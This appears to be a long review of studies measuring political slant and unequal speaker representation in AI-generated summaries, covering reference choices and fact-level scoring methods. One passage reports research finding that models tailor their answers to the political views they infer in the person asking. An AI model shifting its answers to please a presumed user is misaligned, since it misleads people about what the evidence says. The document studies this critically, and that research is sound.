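Summarizing a parliamentary debate requires choosing which speakers to include. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarize 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches. Ordinary similarity scores are a poor test of such summaries. In the paper's toy example, three men argue about spending money on doughnuts, and a summary that omits one of them scores higher than an accurate paraphrase of all three.

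They therefore scored each speaker separately. Using only the summary, another model, Qwen3, extracted everything attributed to a given speaker. A program then scored the extract against the original speech, with 0 meaning that nothing of the speech survived. Three human experts checked a sample of Qwen3's extractions and judged 96% accurate.

The time at which someone spoke made a large difference. The study's regression coefficients imply the following scores when a model summarizes the whole debate in one step:

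| Model | First speaker | Middle speaker | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

GPT-5 treated speakers most evenly. The Claude models favoured early speakers, while Phi-4 and Gemma favoured late ones and omitted many in the middle. Favouring speakers by position can have a political effect even if the model has no political preference. For example, if a parliament's rules let the largest parties speak first, a model that favours early speakers will favour large parties.

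Telling models to give all speakers equal attention did not significantly reduce the effect of speaking order in any model. It seems to have made matters worse with GPT-5, where the implied score for a middle speaker fell from 0.42 to 0.28.

Changing the procedure worked better. The model first summarized each speech separately under fixed headings, such as the speaker's position and proposals. It then combined the material under each heading and used it to write the final summary. For Claude Sonnet 4, this raised the implied score of a middle speaker from 0.17 to 0.26 and lowered the first speaker's from 0.46 to 0.38. Phi-4's score for a middle speaker rose from 0.08 to 0.15.

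The Claude models also represented left-of-centre speakers more fully than others who spoke at the same point in a debate. Phi-4 did the same, but only under the step-by-step procedure, because its one-step summaries left out too many speakers of every party for a difference to show. The gap arose mainly because the models left out what other speakers had said, not because they misreported it. Cunningham and colleagues controlled for speaking order but not for the length or content of the speeches, so the gap may exist because left-of-centre speakers' speeches were easier to summarize.

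Speakers of languages other than English also fared worse in the Claude models' summaries, though language mattered less than speaking order. The difference remained when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations, so some of it may come from the translations or from the scoring program, which compared English extracts with speeches in other languages.

### An early test with swapped names

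Debates differ in content as well as in who is speaking. Zhou and Tan (2023), in *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, kept the content the same and changed only a politician's name. They took 157,648 news articles that mentioned Donald Trump but not Joe Biden, and 85,952 that mentioned Biden but not Trump. They replaced the name with another president's and compared the summaries of the two versions.

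Three models that write their own sentences (PEGASUS, BART and ProphetNet) generally named Trump less often than Biden, Barack Obama or George W. Bush in the same article. They also used the word "administration" less often in summaries about Trump. Most models attached the title "Vice President" to Biden more than to the others, even in articles from 2021, when he was president. PEGASUS, BART and ProphetNet were trained to summarize on news published between 2007 and 2015, and Biden was vice president for most of that period.

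Zhou and Tan do not interpret the results as bias against Trump. Some swapped articles must have described implausible events, such as Bush campaigning in 2020, and a model might reasonably summarize those differently. All the models also predate ChatGPT, so the results are now mostly of historical interest, but the method would work just as well on current models, with or without a viewpoint instruction.

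### Do personas choose like-minded sources?

There is almost no direct evidence on how a viewpoint changes a summary's sources. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) reports finding no earlier study of how personalization affects the citations of AI search engines. The test of ChatGPT with imaginary Republican and Democratic voters came close to providing such evidence, but its results for news stories were inconclusive.

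The closest experiment with personas used simulated sources instead of news outlets. In *Mind the (Belief) Gap*, Borah, Houalla and Mihalcea (2025) had 50 agents with differing political views try to recognize a meaningless pattern in sentences. Each agent first saw how often four sources recognized the pattern correctly and how often they shared its politics. It could then consult one of two sources about its own answer. In the key trials, one source agreed with the agent's politics 80% of the time but was right about the pattern only half the time. The other agreed 20% of the time and was right 80% of the time.

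Agents chose the like-minded source in 72% of these trials with GPT-3.5, 83% with Qwen 2.5 and 89% with Llama 3. An agent that had lost track of which source was accurate would have chosen the like-minded one about half the time, so shared politics probably affected the choice. A reminder about accuracy lowered Qwen's figure to 65% but Llama's only to 88%. The experiment suggests that a conservative persona might consult conservative outlets even when others are more reliable. But the agents chose between records of agreement in an artificial game, which is weak evidence of how they would choose between *National Review* and Reuters for a summary.

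Researchers could test this simply and directly by repeating the AllSides experiment with a left persona, a right persona and no persona. They would ask the model for a summary instead of a choice, and record which outlets the summary cites and whom it names. Hiding and swapping the outlets' names would show whether the persona's effect depends on the outlet or on the article.

### Products that cite partisan sources

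Truth Social, President Trump's social media platform, launched an AI search tool in August 2025 that runs on the search engine Perplexity. Axios' *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* (2025) describes a test in which reporters put seven questions to both the tool and Perplexity's public website. Fox News was the most common source, or the only one, in all seven of Truth Social's answers. The other sources were Fox Business, *The Washington Times* and *The Epoch Times*. Perplexity's own site cited a wider range, including Wikipedia, NPR and Politico, and the two sets of sources did not overlap. eWeek's *Truth Search AI Launches Through Trump Media Partnership With Perplexity* mentions tests by The Verge in which the tool also repeatedly cited a small set of outlets.

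Most of the answers were still similar. Nearly all of the questions were about matters of record, such as whether Trump lost the 2020 election, and different sets of outlets can support the same answer to those. A restricted set of sources might change the answer much more on a question such as whether to raise the minimum wage. Perplexity told Axios that its customers can limit the sources and that Truth Social would be responsible for any limit. Truth Social's announcement did not mention a restriction, and its parent company did not respond to questions. The test therefore shows that the tool used a narrow set of sources, but not how it came to use them.

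Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025, is a less clear case because xAI presents its articles as more neutral than Wikipedia's. xAI's model Grok writes the articles. *What did Elon change?* (2025) compares the two encyclopedias' citations. Grokipedia cited Breitbart 566 times, the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* 2,903 times and Iran's Press TV 778 times, while the Wikipedia articles in the comparison cited each at most once. Grokipedia also cited posts on X, a social network that belongs to the same group as xAI, about 40,000 more times than Wikipedia did.

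These counts suggest lower standards for sources at least as much as a political viewpoint. Ancient Origins, which critics accuse of promoting pseudoscience, was one of the most frequent additions, with 7,665 citations. The additions also included Chinese and Iranian state media, which an American conservative would be unlikely to choose.

Evidence of a political lean comes from the text of the articles instead. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had four models rate articles on 1,394 politicians. The models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased, compared with 29.7% of Wikipedia's, and Grokipedia particularly favoured politicians on the economic right. Even Grok rated Grokipedia slightly less neutral than Wikipedia. The average Grokipedia article in the sample shrank from about 15,500 words to 6,500 between versions 0.1 and 0.2, so citation counts from the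 first version may be out of date.

### Equal citations, unequal positions

Counting sources can miss a slant that depends on where they appear. The two summaries below are invented, as are the senators:

> A $15 minimum wage would reduce the number of people in poverty by 0.9 million, Senator Ruiz said on Tuesday. Critics say it would reduce employment by 1.4 million workers.

> A $15 minimum wage would reduce employment by 1.4 million workers, Senator Cole said on Tuesday. Supporters say it would reduce the number of people in poverty by 0.9 million.

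In both summaries, one side introduces the subject and the other only replies. The side that speaks first is also represented by a named official, while the other is an anonymous group. A count of facts or citations would not show this imbalance, because both summaries contain the same two facts and give each side one sentence and one source.

The anonymity is easier to judge. If the source article quotes both senators by name, a short summary can name both or neither, but there should be a reason for naming only one. The speaker-by-speaker method from the parliamentary study would detect the missing name, because a search for Senator Cole in the first summary would find nothing.

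Slant is harder to judge from the order of speakers, since somebody has to come first. The first summary could open with supporters because Senator Ruiz introduced the bill on Tuesday and news reports begin with what is new. That explanation fails if the same model also opens with supporters on the day an opponent makes the news. Order in a single summary is therefore weak evidence of slant, while a consistent preference across many stories is much stronger evidence.

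A researcher could test for that preference by writing matched articles in which each side makes the news equally often, then counting how often each side opens the summary. The articles would also vary which side they quote first, to account for models' reliance on early passages. Repeating the count with instructions to take a left-wing or right-wing viewpoint would show whether the viewpoint changes which side opens the summary.

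## What can serve as a neutral reference

A researcher who writes matched articles decides what each side says, so the articles show what an even-handed summary would contain. Real news has no such built-in reference, so a researcher has to compare a summary of it with something else to call it slanted. The candidates are a human-written roundup of several outlets, a centre outlet's report, the facts that outlets on all sides report, the source article with its author's slant intact, and the model's own default summary. The default summary needs the most testing because it takes almost no effort to produce, which makes it tempting to use.

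### A human-written roundup

Besides rating outlets, AllSides publishes short roundups of the day's stories, each written by an expert and linked to a left, a centre and a right article on the same event. In *NeuS*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2022) collected 3,564 roundups, each with its three articles, and trained models to write the roundup from the articles. The argument for using these roundups as a reference is that a person has read the competing accounts and tried to write something neutral. A similar argument supports using Wikipedia, which was the comparison text in an experiment on readers.

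Lee and colleagues also used the roundups to measure charged language. They took a dictionary that scores words for valence (how positive or negative a word is) and arousal (how strong the feeling is), and scored each model's summary in three steps:

1. Remove every word that also appears in the roundup.
2. Of the words that remain, keep those with a valence above 0.65 or below 0.35.
3. Add up the arousal scores of those words.

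The final score is the average over all the summaries. Removing the roundup's words stops the measure from penalizing a summary because its subject is grim. The word "riot", for example, counts only if it doesn't appear in the roundup. To check the measure, Lee and colleagues showed annotators from outside the United States 50 pairs of summaries and asked which summary in each pair was more biased. The majority chose the one with the higher score 80% of the time.

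The measure detects only loaded words. A summary of the minimum-wage report that left out poverty could score zero if it used calm words. A long summary is also more likely to score badly than a short one, because the arousal scores are added, not averaged.

The main objection to the roundup is that it contains one editor's selection of facts. If the editor leaves out the deficit, a summary that mentions it appears to have added a fact, and if the editor uses a loaded word, it won't count as slant when the model uses it too. Having several editors compile roundups separately would show how much the selection depends on the editor, but would lose much of the convenience of using existing roundups.

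### A centre outlet's report

A centre outlet has usually covered the same event on the same day, so nobody needs to write a roundup. But Lee and colleagues warn that centre outlets' reports can contain framing bias. In one of their examples, President Trump held back military aid to Ukraine in 2019 shortly before a phone call with its president. The left and centre headlines both mentioned the call, which suggests a connection between the call and the decision to hold back aid. The right headline gave the administration's explanation, concern about corruption, and said the administration had complained of a media "frenzy".

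Only the right headline looks slanted when the centre headline is the reference. That may be correct, since the timing was important. But the centre label doesn't prove it, and someone who believed the administration's explanation would say the centre headline was slanted.

An outlet's label may also not fit the individual article. Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, measured the slant of about a million articles that some 100 US outlets published in 2019. Roughly 70% of the variation in slant was between articles from the same outlet rather than between outlets.

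The 70% figure is based on ratings by two experts, who read articles without being told the outlet and placed them on a seven-point scale from very left-wing to very right-wing. Disagreement between the raters would look like variation within outlets, so Braghieri and colleagues estimated how much of the variation was disagreement and subtracted it. Without that correction, the share within outlets would have been higher.

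The result limits how well any outlet label can predict the slant of an individual article. If differences between outlets account for 30% of the variation, even a perfect score for every outlet would have a correlation of only √0.30, or about 0.55, with the slant of individual articles. A label with three categories would have a lower correlation. At both *The New York Times* and Fox News, at least half of the articles were neutral or leaned against the outlet's usual side.

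Outlet labels remain useful for describing outlets. When Braghieri and colleagues averaged their article scores by outlet, the averages correlated at 0.87 with an established outlet rating. Their sample included opinion pieces, which were much more slanted than other articles, so labels may work somewhat better for news reports alone. But a study that picks one left, one centre and one right article by their publishers' labels can't assume that the three are balanced. *When Bigger Isn't Better* picked articles this way and lists it as a limitation.

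Rating each article separately would solve the labelling problem but would not produce a neutral text. Braghieri and colleagues call an article "moderate" if raters placed it near the middle of the scale, and they say that moderate does not mean unbiased. An article can be rated near the middle because it leaves out everything that either side cares about.

### The facts that all sides report

In the examples that Lee and colleagues studied, informational bias was mostly extra information added to the main facts of a story. This suggests building a reference by removing whatever only one side added. If more than one side reports a fact, that is some evidence that it matters, and a reference built this way doesn't depend on one editor or on a model.

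A reference built only from facts that both sides report may contain little. In the minimum-wage example, the left and right summaries share only the Bill fact, so the reference would mention neither jobs nor poverty. A summary that reported both would then appear to contain two slanted additions, although it would be more informative and more balanced than either source. Braghieri and colleagues give a similar example from real coverage, in which the Congressional Budget Office assessed a reform on two dimensions and news articles reported only one of them.

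The shared core also depends on which outlets the researcher includes. Adding an outlet can remove facts from the core but never add them, so an important fact is lost if even one careless article omits it. The core would also exclude an investigation that only one outlet had published.

Pooling every fact that at least one outlet reported avoids these losses. The pool would include the facts about both jobs and poverty, and a program could check which of the pooled facts each summary expresses. However, the pool would also include trivia and errors, and someone would still have to decide how much each fact matters. When the news is about a public document, the document is a better source for the pool than the coverage, because it includes facts that no outlet reported.

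### Fidelity to the author

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) argue in *P3SUM* that a good summary keeps the source author's political perspective, including any slant, rather than aiming for neutrality. This is persuasive for opinion pieces. If a reader asks for a summary of a column against the minimum wage and receives a balanced account of the issue, the summary misleads them about what the columnist thinks.

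Liu and colleagues tested whether models meet this standard, using a classifier that labels a text left, centre or right. They compared its label for each article with its label for the summary. Existing systems changed the stance in more than half of their summaries, and about a quarter of summaries moved to the partisan extremes.

The researchers' own system, P3SUM, starts from random noise and refines all the words of the summary together over 1,000 steps. At each step, the classifier estimates the draft's leaning, and the system adjusts the draft towards the article's leaning. On three collections of news, 54% to 55% of its summaries received the same label as the article, compared with 49% to 54% for the best competing system on each collection.

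Even a system built to preserve stance changed it nearly half the time, according to a classifier that also guided the system's writing. Some of those changes may be labelling errors, since a short summary gives a classifier less text to judge than a full article. Telling ordinary language models to preserve the stance had mixed results. It raised Llama 2's success rate from 43% to 52% on one collection and lowered it slightly on the other two.

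The main objection to using the source article as the reference is that a faithful summary repeats the article's omissions. If a news report on a minimum wage bill ignores the effect on poverty, a summary that also ignores it gets a perfect score. Measuring fidelity can show whether the summarizer changed the slant, but not whether the reader gets a fair account of the bill. It also doesn't work when a model merges several articles, because there is no single author to be faithful to.

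The same result can be judged a success or a failure depending on whether summaries are meant to be neutral or faithful to their source. The browser tools that Xia and colleagues tested gave about three in ten slanted articles a more neutral summary, which is an improvement for readers who want neutral news but an error for those who want to know what the journalist wrote. Xia and colleagues acknowledge the case for fidelity, noting that a journalist's emphasis and tone can tell readers how important or urgent an event is. Liscio and colleagues aimed for fidelity by trying to make summaries keep an article's moral language.

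### The default summary

The default summary is the right baseline for finding out what the word "left" in a prompt changed, and it doesn't need to be neutral for this purpose. Its advantage over the other references is that it comes from the same model and source as the left summary and can have the same length, so comparing the two cancels out many of the model's habits. For example, if the model always favours the opening paragraphs, both summaries will show it.

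The reference summary must be neutral if the researcher wants to say how slanted the left summary is. Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024), in *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, tested whether a model's default summary is neutral, using 20,344 news articles on abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. Four models (LLaMA-7B, Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B and PaLM 2) wrote a default summary, a pro-Democratic summary and a pro-Republican summary of each article.

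The researchers then trained one classifier to tell default summaries from Democratic ones, and another to tell default summaries from Republican ones. A classifier does badly when two sets of texts are alike, so they defined

polarization index = accuracy on Democratic versus default − accuracy on Republican versus default

A negative value means the default summaries were harder to tell apart from the Democratic ones. The index averaged −2.8 percentage points and was negative for all five topics. LLaMA had the most negative average, at −4.9, and Vicuna's was almost zero. The most extreme single result was −9.5, for PaLM 2 on guns.

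The difference is in a consistent direction, but the classifiers were poor at both tasks. Their accuracy on summaries from the model they were trained on averaged 55% for Democratic summaries and 58% for Republican ones, where chance is 50%. With both so close to chance, the three-point difference is a small lean.

Default summaries that look closer to the Democratic ones may not have a political lean. If a model exaggerates when it imitates a Republican but is restrained when it imitates a Democrat, its default summaries would look closer to the Democratic ones even if they were exactly halfway between the two parties. The classifiers could also use differences unrelated to politics. For example, LLaMA's Republican summaries were about 15 words longer than its default ones, while its Democratic summaries were only about 10 words longer. The words most typical of Republican summaries about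 guns included "find", "news" and "rare".

### Default summaries against human ones

*Frame In, Frame Out* used human summaries as its baseline. It covered 15,499 summaries that 27 systems wrote of BBC articles, and the one-sentence human summaries of the same articles. Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was framed, meaning it presented the event through a recognizable interpretation. In one example, the human summary reports that a study found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages, while the system's summary says that a "growing scandal" has hit the country.

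An expert in framing analysis checked 320 of the systems' summaries. The expert agreed with 77.8% of the jury's "framed" labels, and found framing in 16.3% of the summaries that the jury had called not framed. The study corrected for these errors with the formula

framing rate = 0.778 × (share labelled framed) + 0.163 × (share labelled not framed)

Human summaries of political news had a framing rate of about 53%, and nearly all of the more capable models exceeded it. The human rate for health and science was 31%, and many of the larger models exceeded that too. Systems fine-tuned on the BBC summaries framed less than their base versions.

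Length could explain part of the gap. The human summaries are single sentences, while the texts labelled as framed averaged 147 words and the others 83, so many of the systems must have written much more than a sentence. But the correlation between length and framing was only 0.19, so there may be other causes. The results also concern models from the GPT-4 period and earlier.

If about half of the one-sentence political summaries that people wrote for the BBC were framed, a summary can't be assumed to be a neutral reference just because a person wrote it. This doesn't show that the summaries were politically biased, because the study recorded whether a summary was framed but not which side the framing helped.

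### Default summaries against their sources

Xia and colleagues' July 2026 audit used the source article as its baseline and reached the most favourable result, since most changes in slant were towards neutrality. The browsers toned down praise of Republicans far more often than criticism of them, but toned down praise and criticism of Democrats about equally often (in 35% of favourable and 33% of hostile articles).

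To explain the gap, Xia and colleagues read 20 articles and their 60 summaries. Favourable coverage often depended on positive wording or one-sided quotation, which a summarizer easily drops. Hostile coverage more often consisted of substantive criticism, which a summary has to report. Criticism of Republicans also tended to be an article's whole subject, whereas criticism of Democrats was often a secondary theme in an article that praised Republicans.

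This explanation is plausible for the gap in general but less so for Microsoft Edge, which toned down right-leaning articles much more often than left-leaning ones. Edge usually introduced its output as a clear and concise summary, but it wrote "neutral" instead of "concise" for 6.6% of pro-Republican articles and 1.9% of pro-Democratic ones. Xia and colleagues conclude that Edge may be biased towards toning down pro-Republican content.

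The outlet may affect the default summary too. Of the summaries of neutral articles from right-leaning outlets, 9% slanted right and 1% slanted left. When summaries of neutral articles from left-leaning outlets were slanted, the slant was nearly always to the left. The judge might have missed slant in the articles, or the outlet's name on the page might have influenced the browsers' summaries.

The default summary can also include claims that the article doesn't support, which is a problem if a researcher uses it as a list of facts. In the browsers' summaries, 14.7% of sentences contained something that the article neither supported nor contradicted, and 2.5% contradicted the article. Most of these errors were minor, but some were background information from outside the article. A left summary that stuck to the article could therefore appear to have omitted facts that weren't in the article.

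### How the findings fit together

The three studies mostly answer different questions, which is why they seem to disagree about whether default summaries are slanted. For example, on a scale from −10 (strongly left) to +10 (strongly right), a model might summarize an article at −6 with a default summary at −3, a Democratic summary at −5 and a Republican summary at +5. The default summary is less slanted than the article, which matches what Xia and colleagues found. It is also closer to the Democratic summary (2 points away) than to the Republican one (8 points away), a difference that Vijay and colleagues' index would detect. It may still be framed more heavily than the single sentence a BBC journalist would write.

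Gun policy is a real example of this. Vijay and colleagues found the strongest Democratic lean on this topic. In the browser audit, summaries on gun policy were among those that moved furthest to the right of their sources, with browsers toning down 36% of left-leaning articles and 28% of right-leaning ones. Both findings can be true because a summary can be to the right of a left-leaning article and still be closer to a Democratic summary than to a Republican one.

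The findings are compatible, but they may not all describe current models. Vijay and colleagues tested models that were small or are now old, while the browsers' summaries date from February and March 2026. The newer results are more relevant to what readers see today, but nobody seems to have repeated the older comparisons on the newer systems.

### Whom the default summary is for

A model may guess who is asking even when the request states no viewpoint. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* tested this on 30 highly partisan survey questions. Before answering, six models had to guess which option the person asking wanted to hear. When the prompt gave no identity, they chose the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time. The figure was 87% when the person claimed to be a progressive Democrat and 19% when they claimed to be a conservative Republican.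 When asked to describe the anonymous questioner, the models nearly always suggested a researcher, a pollster or an academic.

The models' answers shifted with these expectations, so a default answer may be partly tailored to an assumed academic user. The effect on summaries could be weaker, because models often cited the multiple-choice format as a sign that the user was a researcher, and a request to summarize a news story has no such format. The article also limits how much a model can tailor its summary to the user. Still, a researcher who uses a default summary as a reference should start a new conversation for each article, as Xia and colleagues did, and repeat some requests with different descriptions of the reader, since there is no single default to use if the summaries change.

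Asking explicitly for a fair summary is an alternative, but it has drawbacks. *When Bigger Isn't Better* tried four prompts meant to reduce bias, including one that gave the model the persona of a fair summarizer. Their effects on political balance varied from model to model. In all three model families, the summaries mentioned fewer of the people, places and organizations in the articles than ordinary summaries did. A reference written this way might look balanced because it left out some participants.

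### Too much centre or too little

Kennedy and colleagues report that models converge on the centre, while *When Bigger Isn't Better* reports that they underrepresent it. The table gives some of the second paper's results for summaries of balanced sets of articles, where an even-handed summary would score about 0.33 in every column.

| Model | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.251 | 0.093 | 0.656 |
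| Llama 3 70B | 0.382 | 0.053 | 0.564 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.541 | 0.065 | 0.394 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.266 | 0.223 | 0.511 |

Much of the conflict arises because the two classifiers measured different things. Kennedy and colleagues used Gemini as a judge to give each summary of about 75 words a single label. *When Bigger Isn't Better* used a much smaller model, trained to recognize left, centre and right news articles, to estimate how a summary's content was divided among the three positions.

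The middle sentence of the neutral minimum-wage summary could be split in two, with one sentence reporting the lost jobs and the other the fall in poverty. A classifier that has learned which subjects each side's outlets write about might label the jobs sentence right-leaning and the poverty sentence left-leaning, so neither would add to the centre share. A judge reading the whole summary would probably call it centre, because it presents both sides in calm language. The same text would then be evidence of a missing centre in the study using the classifier and of collapse to the centre in the study using the judge.

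The inputs also differ. Kennedy and colleagues' models summarized single articles, while the models in *When Bigger Isn't Better* combined several and typically wrote hundreds of words. A summary that combines a left-leaning and a right-leaning article can contain plenty of partisan material from both, even if the model handles each cautiously.

Either classifier could also be wrong. Gemini overuses the centre label on news articles. The smaller classifier may underuse it on summaries, which don't read like the articles it was trained on. Running it on summaries that people had judged centrist would test this, and running both classifiers on the same summaries would show how much of the conflict comes from the summarising models rather than the classifiers. Until then, the low centre shares are weak evidence that models favour partisan sources. The differences between models in the table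 are more informative, since the same classifier scored them all. They suggest that one model's default summary can't stand in for another's.

### Equal shares or proportional shares

When a summary draws on several articles, a researcher also has to decide how much space each side deserves. *When Bigger Isn't Better* defines two standards. *Equal fairness* requires the same space for every political position. The classifier labels each sentence of the summary left, centre or right, and the score is

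equality gap = largest share − smallest share

A gap of 0 means perfect equality. *Ratio fairness* requires the summary to keep the proportions of the articles it draws on. Here the classifier runs on the whole summary, and its confidence in each label counts as that label's share. The score is the Wasserstein distance between these shares and the labels' shares in the input articles, which is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. A distance of 0 means the summary is perfectly proportional.

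With equal numbers of left, centre and right articles, ratio fairness and equal fairness require the same proportions. Suppose instead that a search returns six left articles and two right ones. Let *p* be the share of the summary that is left, with the rest right. Ratio fairness requires *p* = 6/8 = 0.75, and equal fairness between the two sides requires *p* = 0.5, so no summary can meet both standards.

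The two errors also trade off exactly. Place left, centre and right one unit apart, so that left and right are two units apart. For any *p* from 0.5 to 0.75,

equality gap = *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

distance from input = 2 × (0.75 − *p*) = 1.5 − 2*p*

The sum is always 0.5, so a summary that gains on one standard loses the same amount on the other. The conflict is greater if the centre counts as a third position, because equal fairness would then require a third of the summary to be centrist when none of the articles is. A summary might still pass both of the study's tests, but only because the classifier labelled the individual sentences differently from the whole text.

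Sets of articles are often uneven. The study collected coverage of 181 events, and when an event had six or more articles, the additional ones came mostly from left-leaning outlets. A summarizer that meets ratio fairness on such a set gives the left more space either because more left-leaning outlets covered the event or because the search found more of them.

A good argument for proportion is that strictly equal space would give a position almost nobody holds as much room as one most experts accept. Vlahos and colleagues told their judges that a neutral encyclopedia article should present significant viewpoints "fairly and proportionally" and should not exaggerate fringe views. But the number of articles is a poor measure of a position's support. If five of the six left articles reprint the same agency report, ratio fairness counts that one report as five and two independent investigations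 by right-leaning outlets as two.

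## How slant is measured fact by fact

Given a reference, a researcher can check which facts a summary kept, which it dropped and which side the choice helped. This requires several judgments, and people or models can get each of them wrong. No published study appears to have applied the whole procedure to news summaries written from a political viewpoint, but researchers have tested its parts on other kinds of text.

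### The procedure step by step

1. Have the model summarize the source several times with no viewpoint and several times with each viewpoint, always at the same length.
2. Split the reference and every summary into atomic facts, which are short statements that each express one checkable proposition and make sense without the surrounding text. The reference's facts form the pool.
3. Match the facts, so that a summary gets credit for a fact in the pool even if it words the fact differently.
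4. Mark each fact in the pool as favouring the left, the right or neither, without knowing which summaries contain it.
5. Score every summary.
6. Compare the viewpoint summaries with the default ones, and the default ones with each other, to see how much the scores vary by chance.

A language model usually splits the summary into facts. The neutral minimum-wage summary reports the lost jobs and the fall in poverty in one sentence, so the model must split that sentence into two facts and replace "it" with the name of the bill. *TriQua* (2026) describes two automatic checks on the result. One tests whether each fact keeps the meaning of the text without adding anything, and the other tests whether a reader could understand the fact on its own.

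In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (Lai, Zou and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o mini checked 300 facts that Gemma 3 27B had extracted from short texts about the news. It rated 97.7% of them as supported by the text and 95% as stating a single proposition. A human check of 50 of these facts gave lower figures, 88% and 86% respectively. Gemma can also extract the same fact twice. From one text about a North Carolina election, it produced two facts that both reported earlier election controversies in the district, which count as two unless someone removes the duplicate.

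*Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2025) compares three methods for the matching step. The most detailed one uses a language model to judge, for two atomic facts at a time, whether the first entails the second, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. A summary covers a fact in the pool if one of its own facts entails it. "The bill would reduce employment by 1.4 million workers" entails "the bill would reduce employment", but not the other way round, so a summary that mentions only unspecified job losses gets no credit for the figure. The method also compares the facts in the pool with each other to merge duplicates. With eight facts in the pool and four in the summary, it makes 120 comparisons.

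The other two methods work with larger pieces of text. One turns the content into questions and compares the answers found in the reference and the summary. The other gives both texts to a model and asks what is missing. Dejl and colleagues checked 50 outputs of each method by hand and found that the pairwise method was fully correct in 48% of cases, the question method in 66% and the direct request in 88%. The pairwise method probably did worst because it judges each fact without context.

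Results from the direct request depended more on which model did the checking than results from the question method did. With long texts, the direct request also sometimes failed to match statements that meant the same thing in different words. A viewpoint instruction is likely to produce that kind of rewording, so the question method may be safer for measuring slant.

Deciding which side a fact favours takes knowledge of the dispute. For human-written news, Zou and colleagues had annotators identify the people, groups or bills involved in each event and label them left, neutral or right. The annotators then judged whether the article presented each of these favourably or unfavourably, and used this to decide which side the event helped. Lai and colleagues used a simpler method, giving each fact the AllSides label of the outlet that reported it.

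### Scoring the minimum-wage example

The simplest score is the overlap between two summaries:

overlap = facts in both summaries / distinct facts in at least one of them

The left summary of the minimum-wage report shares the Bill and Poverty facts with the neutral one. Together the two contain six distinct facts, so their overlap is 2/6, or 0.33. The right summary shares the Bill and Jobs facts with the neutral one and also scores 0.33. The left and right summaries slant in opposite directions, but overlap can't distinguish them.

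Directional tilt can, because it uses the side that each fact favours:

directional tilt = share of left-favouring facts kept − share of right-favouring facts kept

This is how the favourability score in the legal study is calculated, except that left and right replace the two parties to a case. In the table, the supporters' facts count as left-favouring and the opponents' as right-favouring. Coverage is the share of the pool's eight facts that a summary contains.

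| Summary | Facts | Overlap with neutral | Coverage | Tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Bill, Poverty, Workers below $15, Workers above $15 | 0.33 | 0.50 | +1 |
| Neutral | Bill, Jobs, Poverty, Uncertainty | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Right | Bill, Jobs, Deficit, Prices | 0.33 | 0.50 | −1 |
| Second default run | Bill, Jobs, Poverty, Workers below $15 | 0.60 | 0.50 | +0.33 |

The last row is a hypothetical second run of a model whose default was the neutral summary. In this run, the model replaced the Uncertainty fact with the Workers below $15 fact. The two default summaries overlap by only 0.6, even though they differ only by chance, so the left summary's overlap of 0.33 is less striking than it first looks. The second default summary also has an overlap of 0.6 with the left one, so a researcher who happened to use it as the reference would conclude that the left instruction had changed rather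 little.

Chance also affects tilt. With three facts on each side, adding or dropping one changes the tilt by a third. If twenty default runs had tilts between −0.33 and +0.33, a left summary at +0.33 could be due to chance, but a consistent +1 across the left runs would be clear evidence of slant. With thirty facts on each side, one fact would change the tilt by only a tenth as much, and averaging over many documents would reduce the noise further.

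The scores also depend on how finely the extractor splits the text. If it split the Bill fact into separate facts for the new wage and the date, the left summary's overlap with the neutral one would rise from 0.33 to 0.43 (three of seven). If it merged the two facts about workers into one, the supporters would have two facts instead of three, and the neutral summary's tilt would rise from 0 to +0.17 even though its text had not changed. The same extractor should therefore process every text in a comparison.

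### PoliFrameQA

Lai and colleagues built PoliFrameQA, a test that counts politically slanted facts in models' output. It covers question answering, not summaries, and its main prompts don't request a viewpoint. Each of its 1,907 questions comes with a left, a centre and a right article on the same issue, any one of which contains enough information to answer it. The model receives all three and writes one answer.

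To build the pool, GPT-4o mini answered every question three times, each time from a single article. Splitting these answers produced about 71,400 atomic facts. About 47,000 were shared, meaning they appeared in answers from at least two sides. The rest came from one side only. A detector labelled about 19,200 of these as neutral and about 5,200 as informationally biased, meaning that including them might sway a reader's interpretation.

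Five people judged each of 594 one-sided facts. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.46, or 0.29 on a version that allows for how rarely they chose "biased". Lai and colleagues prefer the higher figure because the other version gives low scores when one label is rare. Their detector, which combines Gemma 3 27B with a small classifier for biased sentences, agreed with the majority of annotators at 0.45 on 386 facts not used to set it up. A single annotator agreed with the majority of the other four at about 0.35. The detector therefore agrees with the majority roughly as well as one person does, though people often disagree about which facts are biased.

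The number of biased facts also depends on a cut-off. The detector estimates what share of annotators would call a fact biased, and labels the fact biased if that share is at least 0.30. Lowering the cut-off to 0.25 would label 1,731 more facts as biased, an increase of about a third, and raising it to 0.35 would label 809 fewer.

PoliFrameQA has three measures:

Coverage = shared and neutral facts in the answer / all shared and neutral facts in the pool

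BiasRatio = biased facts in the answer / all facts in the answer

Per-side bias = one side's biased facts in the answer / all of that side's biased facts in the pool

The next table gives the results for four of the five models in the main test. It leaves out GPT-4o mini, which Lai and colleagues also exclude from their rankings because it wrote the texts used to build the pool.

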